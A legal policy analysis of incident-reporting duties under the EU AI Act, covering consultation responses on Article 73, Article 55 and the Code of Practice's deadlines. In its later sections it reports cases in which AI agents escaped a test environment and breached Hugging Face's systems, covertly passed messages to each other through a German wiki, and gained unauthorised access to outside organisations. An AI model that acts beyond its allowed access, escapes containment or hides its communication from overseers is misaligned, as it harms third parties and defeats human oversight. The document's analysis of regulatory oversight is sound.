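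Business groups complained most about double reporting. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks, called for a "report once" principle in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). On overlap with DORA, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, AFME answered "always". The only incidents it could think of that the AI Act would cover and those three laws would not were breaches of fundamental rights, and it regarded reports of those as duplicates of GDPR reports. It therefore wanted the exception to cover rights breaches as well.

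This goes too far, because the GDPR requires reports of personal data breaches, which are security failures that lead to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. In AFME's own example, an update to a general-purpose model introduces a bias, and a recruitment system built on the model starts to reject candidates from a particular group. Nobody has lost or leaked any data, so the GDPR would not require a breach report. In any case, Article 73(9) expressly keeps breaches of fundamental rights reportable, and the Commission cannot change that through guidance.

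AFME also proposed correcting the odd sentence about financial entities to refer to IT systems "deployed by financial entities". This would make the sentence understandable, but would also exempt software firms that have no DORA duties of their own.

AFME's practical proposals are better. It wants any future EU reporting hub to accept AI Act reports, and the form to include the reference numbers of reports made under other laws. A company could then describe an incident once, and each authority would still get the information it needs. The Cyber Resilience Act's platform already works much like this.

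The medical-device industry has raised similar concerns outside this consultation. BVMed, the German medical technology association, argued in a paper on the AI Act that any additional duties must fit into the existing medical-device framework. MedTech Europe's *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (2026) welcomed the EU's wider effort to simplify its digital laws. Article 73(10) already gives manufacturers much of what BVMed wants on incident reporting, though they must still report one category of incident that the medical-device rules were not designed to capture.

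### How serious is serious enough?

BSA (2025), which represents software companies, asked for a proportionate definition of a serious incident. It warned in its press statement that if companies had to report "every time an AI model hiccups", the system would become noisy and costly, and authorities would find it harder to spot serious cases. The general point is right, but the draft doesn't require companies to report hiccups that cause none of the listed harms.

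AFME objected that the "large scale" test for rights breaches has no numerical threshold. It asked for objective criteria like the 5% threshold for property damage. It also found the combination of "likely" and "indirect" causation confusing without numbers.

A numerical threshold would make compliance easier, but it would also let providers ignore smaller breaches. If the threshold were 1,000 people, a provider could leave unreported a system that rejected all 900 minority applicants in a small region. The Commission could instead set a number above which a breach always counts as large-scale, and list factors for smaller cases, such as how badly each person suffered. Causation is harder to quantify, because few companies could say whether the chance that their system caused an injury was 40% or 60%.

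### Deadlines and who reports

AFME objected that a deployer has 24 hours to tell the provider about an incident, while the provider has up to 15 days to report it. But the deployer only has to pass on what it has seen, and the provider cannot start to investigate until it hears about the problem. The Act also requires deployers to inform providers "immediately", so the Commission could not have given them two weeks.

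AFME had a stronger case when it asked for more guidance on when a deployer must take over the provider's duties. The Commission could let a deployer in this position file a short report of what it knows and leave the technical analysis until the provider responds.

AFME also wanted deployers not to have to file a separate report when the provider has filed one. The Act requires deployers to inform the authorities, so the Commission probably can't remove that requirement, but it could accept a joint report.

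AFME wanted the restriction on altering a system to cover only changes that "may significantly affect" an investigation, because software updates are a normal part of fixing an incident. The concern is understandable, but a company only needs to send the authorities a short message before the update. The word "significantly" would also let the company under investigation judge which evidence matters.

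Some of AFME's requests would have expanded reporting. It wanted the form to record the categories of personal data involved, the legal basis for using them and any automated decision-making. It also wanted a secure way to attach logs and details of model and dataset versions, which would help authorities find the cause of an incident.

### Near misses and publication

Article 73 leaves out near misses, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents. It lists several uses for incident reports, including preventing repeats, discovering new risks and checking whether safety measures work. Reports of near misses can serve all of these purposes before anyone is hurt.

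The argument against this is volume, because a busy system may produce thousands of small errors that somebody catches in time. BSA's warning about noise applies much better to these errors than to actual harm. The Future Society (2026), an AI governance group, reported on discussions in Athens that were separate from the consultation. It found that people still dispute whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive, and concluded that incidents come to light too late.

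The Commission cannot extend Article 73 to near misses through guidance, but it could invite voluntary reports, perhaps of errors that a human caught only at the last moment.

Some near misses will still reach the authorities under Article 20(2) of the Act. A provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate immediately and inform the market surveillance authority, even if nobody has been harmed yet. The provider of a system that keeps misranking emergency calls would probably have to report the problem even if dispatchers had corrected every error. However, Article 20(2) sets no deadline in days, and the Commission's form is not designed for these reports.

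The Commission did not ask whether authorities should publish the reports, and AFME did not raise the matter. Yet some of the uses that *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* lists depend on outsiders having access. Insurers, for example, need data on past incidents to estimate risks.

Companies have reason to prefer secrecy because a published report could reveal trade secrets, help attackers or invite lawsuits. The Future Society notes that it is already hard to give companies incentives to disclose incidents, and automatic publication could make them more reluctant to report doubtful cases. Authorities could avoid most of these problems by publishing anonymous summaries that give the type of system, the harm and the cause.

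## What must providers of the most capable general-purpose models report?

Article 55 covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them, including possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also report to national authorities "as appropriate", a phrase the Act doesn't explain.

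The draft guidance of September 2025 leaves this duty out because Article 73(7) asked the Commission only for guidance on Article 73.

One event can still trigger both duties. In AFME's example, a model update makes a recruitment tool biased. The model's provider might have to report this under Article 55, and the toolmaker might have to report it under Article 73 once the high-risk rules apply.

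### A definition written for systems

Article 55 uses the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*. A model is only a component of a system, so on a strict reading, a failure of the model alone could never be a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c) would then have little effect, which lawmakers can hardly have intended.

According to *AI Act Incident Notification*, Recital 110 contradicts the definition of a serious incident. The recital, on systemic risk, refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" of models, while the definition covers only harm that has already happened.

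Two documents from 2025 partly fill the gap. The first is the Commission's guidelines on the obligations of general-purpose model providers, which interpret the Act. They count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that they aren't binding.

The second is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter, signatories agree to report harm that their *models* have led to, and the chapter sets a deadline for each type of harm. The types are the four harms in Article 3(49) plus serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A provider that hasn't signed must show compliance in some other way.

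Neither document can change the Act. If the EU's Court of Justice decided that the four harms were a complete list for models too, signatories would have promised more than the law requires.

### What signatories promise in Commitment 9

A model provider often can't see what its customers do with the model, so it has to look for incidents. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, signatories to the Code must monitor outside sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also give users, third parties and companies that build on the model a clear way to report incidents. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the Code's measure on monitoring after release also suggests watching software repositories, public forums and social media.

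The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what the first report must contain, as far as the provider knows it:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's role
- what the provider has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

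A provider that lacks some of this information must say so in the report. Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguard failures. They also cover related patterns the provider has noticed since release, which can include near misses.

| What the model led to | Latest time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
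| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The provider doesn't need proof that its model was responsible. After a death, for example, a reasonable suspicion is enough.

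The provider must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The provider may group similar incidents if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. It must keep the records for at least five years.

Near misses have a larger role in the Code than under Article 73. Hennis finds that under three other measures of the Code, a near miss can be a reason for a company to reassess its safety framework, update its report on a model or identify new risks. But under Commitment 9, signatories report near misses to the AI Office only as background to a serious incident. They don't have to report a near miss on its own.

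### The template of November 2025

The Commission published a reporting template for systemic-risk models on 4 November 2025, three days before the consultation on the Article 73 draft closed. Its fields follow Commitment 9, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

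Act legal would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, like the one in the European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems.

The Commission also says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Hennis quotes the same assurance from the Code. Act legal compares this to data protection law, under which a company that reports a data breach doesn't automatically face a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The assurance is useful, but a company's report that its safeguards failed is still evidence of the failure, and the assurance doesn't stop the Commission from asking why they failed.

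### How the duty differs from Article 73

| | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| Recipient | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office in some cases | AI Office, and national authorities "as appropriate" |
| Trigger | One of the four harms in Article 3(49) | "Serious incidents", with no separate definition for models |
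| Cybersecurity breach | Reportable only if it leads to a listed harm | A category of its own in the Code |
| Deadlines | 2, 10 or 15 days, set by the Act | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the Code |

The last row matters most in practice. A high-risk provider that misses an Article 73 deadline has broken the law, but if a signatory takes eight days to report a cyberattack, missing the Code's five-day deadline, the Commission would still have to show that this was an undue delay under the Act. It would probably judge the delay against the Code's deadline.

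The reporting duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models has a vaguer deadline than Article 73 but a clearer penalty. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models directly, whereas the Act's main list of fines doesn't include Article 73.

The deadlines for a single event can also differ. If the biased recruitment tool amounts to a widespread infringement, the toolmaker has two days to report it. The model's provider has 15 days under the Code, which has no shorter limit for breaches that cross borders. Yet the model's provider is more likely to know which other products have the same fault.

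### Hugging Face and the German wiki

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model OpenAI hadn't released, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity skills internally when they left the test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident.

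The second case came to light after the first, although it began earlier. In the spring, OpenAI agents started using a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another. They left about 18,000 posts over two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it misalignment, meaning the models had acted in ways nobody intended.

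On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before the company spoke publicly. The Commission also didn't say which provision the report came under.

Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September) says it did not. But The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), which drew on different news agencies, both say the Commission confirmed receiving a report. This confirmation is the better evidence because it came from a named spokesperson.

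Companies other than OpenAI have also had such incidents. Anthropic has disclosed that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google made a similar disclosure in September about Gemini and three companies.

### Does the duty cover a model that isn't on the market?

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market, which is when most of the riskiest tests happen.

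In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank CEP in August 2026, Küsters argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market and this was an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Küsters calls the gap structural, since companies run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones.

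*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

One reason to think they are right is that the breach involved more than one model. Küsters treats the case as involving only an unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was involved too. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time, Article 2(8) can't easily exempt its part in the breach, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market. This argument wouldn't apply to an incident in which every model was unreleased. It is also weaker if Sol's part was small, and OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was mainly responsible.

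The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check compliance. That describes a planned trial much better than an escape, even one that led to a real attack on Hugging Face.

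So Küsters has the better reading of the text for a purely unreleased model. The result is bad policy, though, because a model that attacks a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not customers can buy it.

Küsters wants the Commission and the AI Office to clarify how companies should report incidents from tests before release, through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. The Code looks the most promising because companies can use it to commit to more than the Act requires, whereas guidance can't override Article 2(8). Act legal already reads Commitment 9 as applying throughout a model's lifecycle, including before deployment. On that reading, signatories have arguably already committed to reporting these incidents, although the Commission might struggle to fine them for failing to do so if the Act doesn't apply.

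The Commission doesn't seem to have taken a public position on whether Article 55(1)(c) covers unreleased models. Officials have said more generally that the EU's existing rules give regulators the tools they need. The same question could arise for the wiki agents, because it is unclear which models they used.

### Does it cover misbehaviour without measurable harm?

The wiki incident is harder to fit into the Act than the Hugging Face breach. Hennis checks it against the definition and finds no death, disruption of critical infrastructure, known breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. It was hardly a cybersecurity breach either, because anyone could edit the site, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Next Web concludes that such misbehaviour has no obvious reporting deadline, even under the Code.

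The Hugging Face breach fits the Code's cybersecurity category easily, but Fischer and Presta point out that it arguably caused none of the harms in Article 3(49). Whether a provider had to report it may therefore depend on the Commission's non-binding guidelines.

Hennis suggests that OpenAI reported the wiki because a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after the company had called for better disclosure. That is plausible, and if so, the AI Office learned about the incident because of public pressure rather than a clear rule.

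A third case suggests that companies can't be relied on to report everything that looks strange. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it couldn't confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv takes this as a sign that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

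The text of the Act may well entitle OpenAI to do so, because odd behaviour that hurts nobody isn't a serious incident. But the wiki incident happened before the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had noticed and promptly reported the wiki incident, the AI Office would have had some warning that the company's agents were acting on outside websites without permission.

Providers do not always notice incidents involving their own models. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, found both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. The Future of Life Institute compared AI companies and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster, and disclosed further cases along with it. The framework should help only with incidents that the company finds.

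### Fines, questions and possible investigations

The duties for models released since 2 August 2025 have applied from that date, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus didn't delay that enforcement date, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures under Articles 91 to 93. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. It can also fine a provider for refusing corrective measures or supplying incomplete information.

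The Hugging Face breach and the wiki activity took place before the Commission had these powers. The Commission may find it difficult to fine a company for a delay that ended before 2 August 2026. A company that still had not filed a required report after that date would be easier to fine.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed in October that such requests had gone out, without naming the companies. She said they concerned security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models.

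By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reports the Commission had received did not give it a full picture.

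On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced formal proceedings by 6 December, although some earlier coverage describes it as already "investigating".

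Bloomberg's sources also said that, despite the research exemption, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would rely not on the duty to report but on the Article 55(1)(b) duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that stem from a model's development. That wording helps the Commission, but Article 2(8) also uses the word "development" to describe what it exempts. If the Commission pursues this argument, it could penalise a company for poor containment without settling whether the company had to report the escape.
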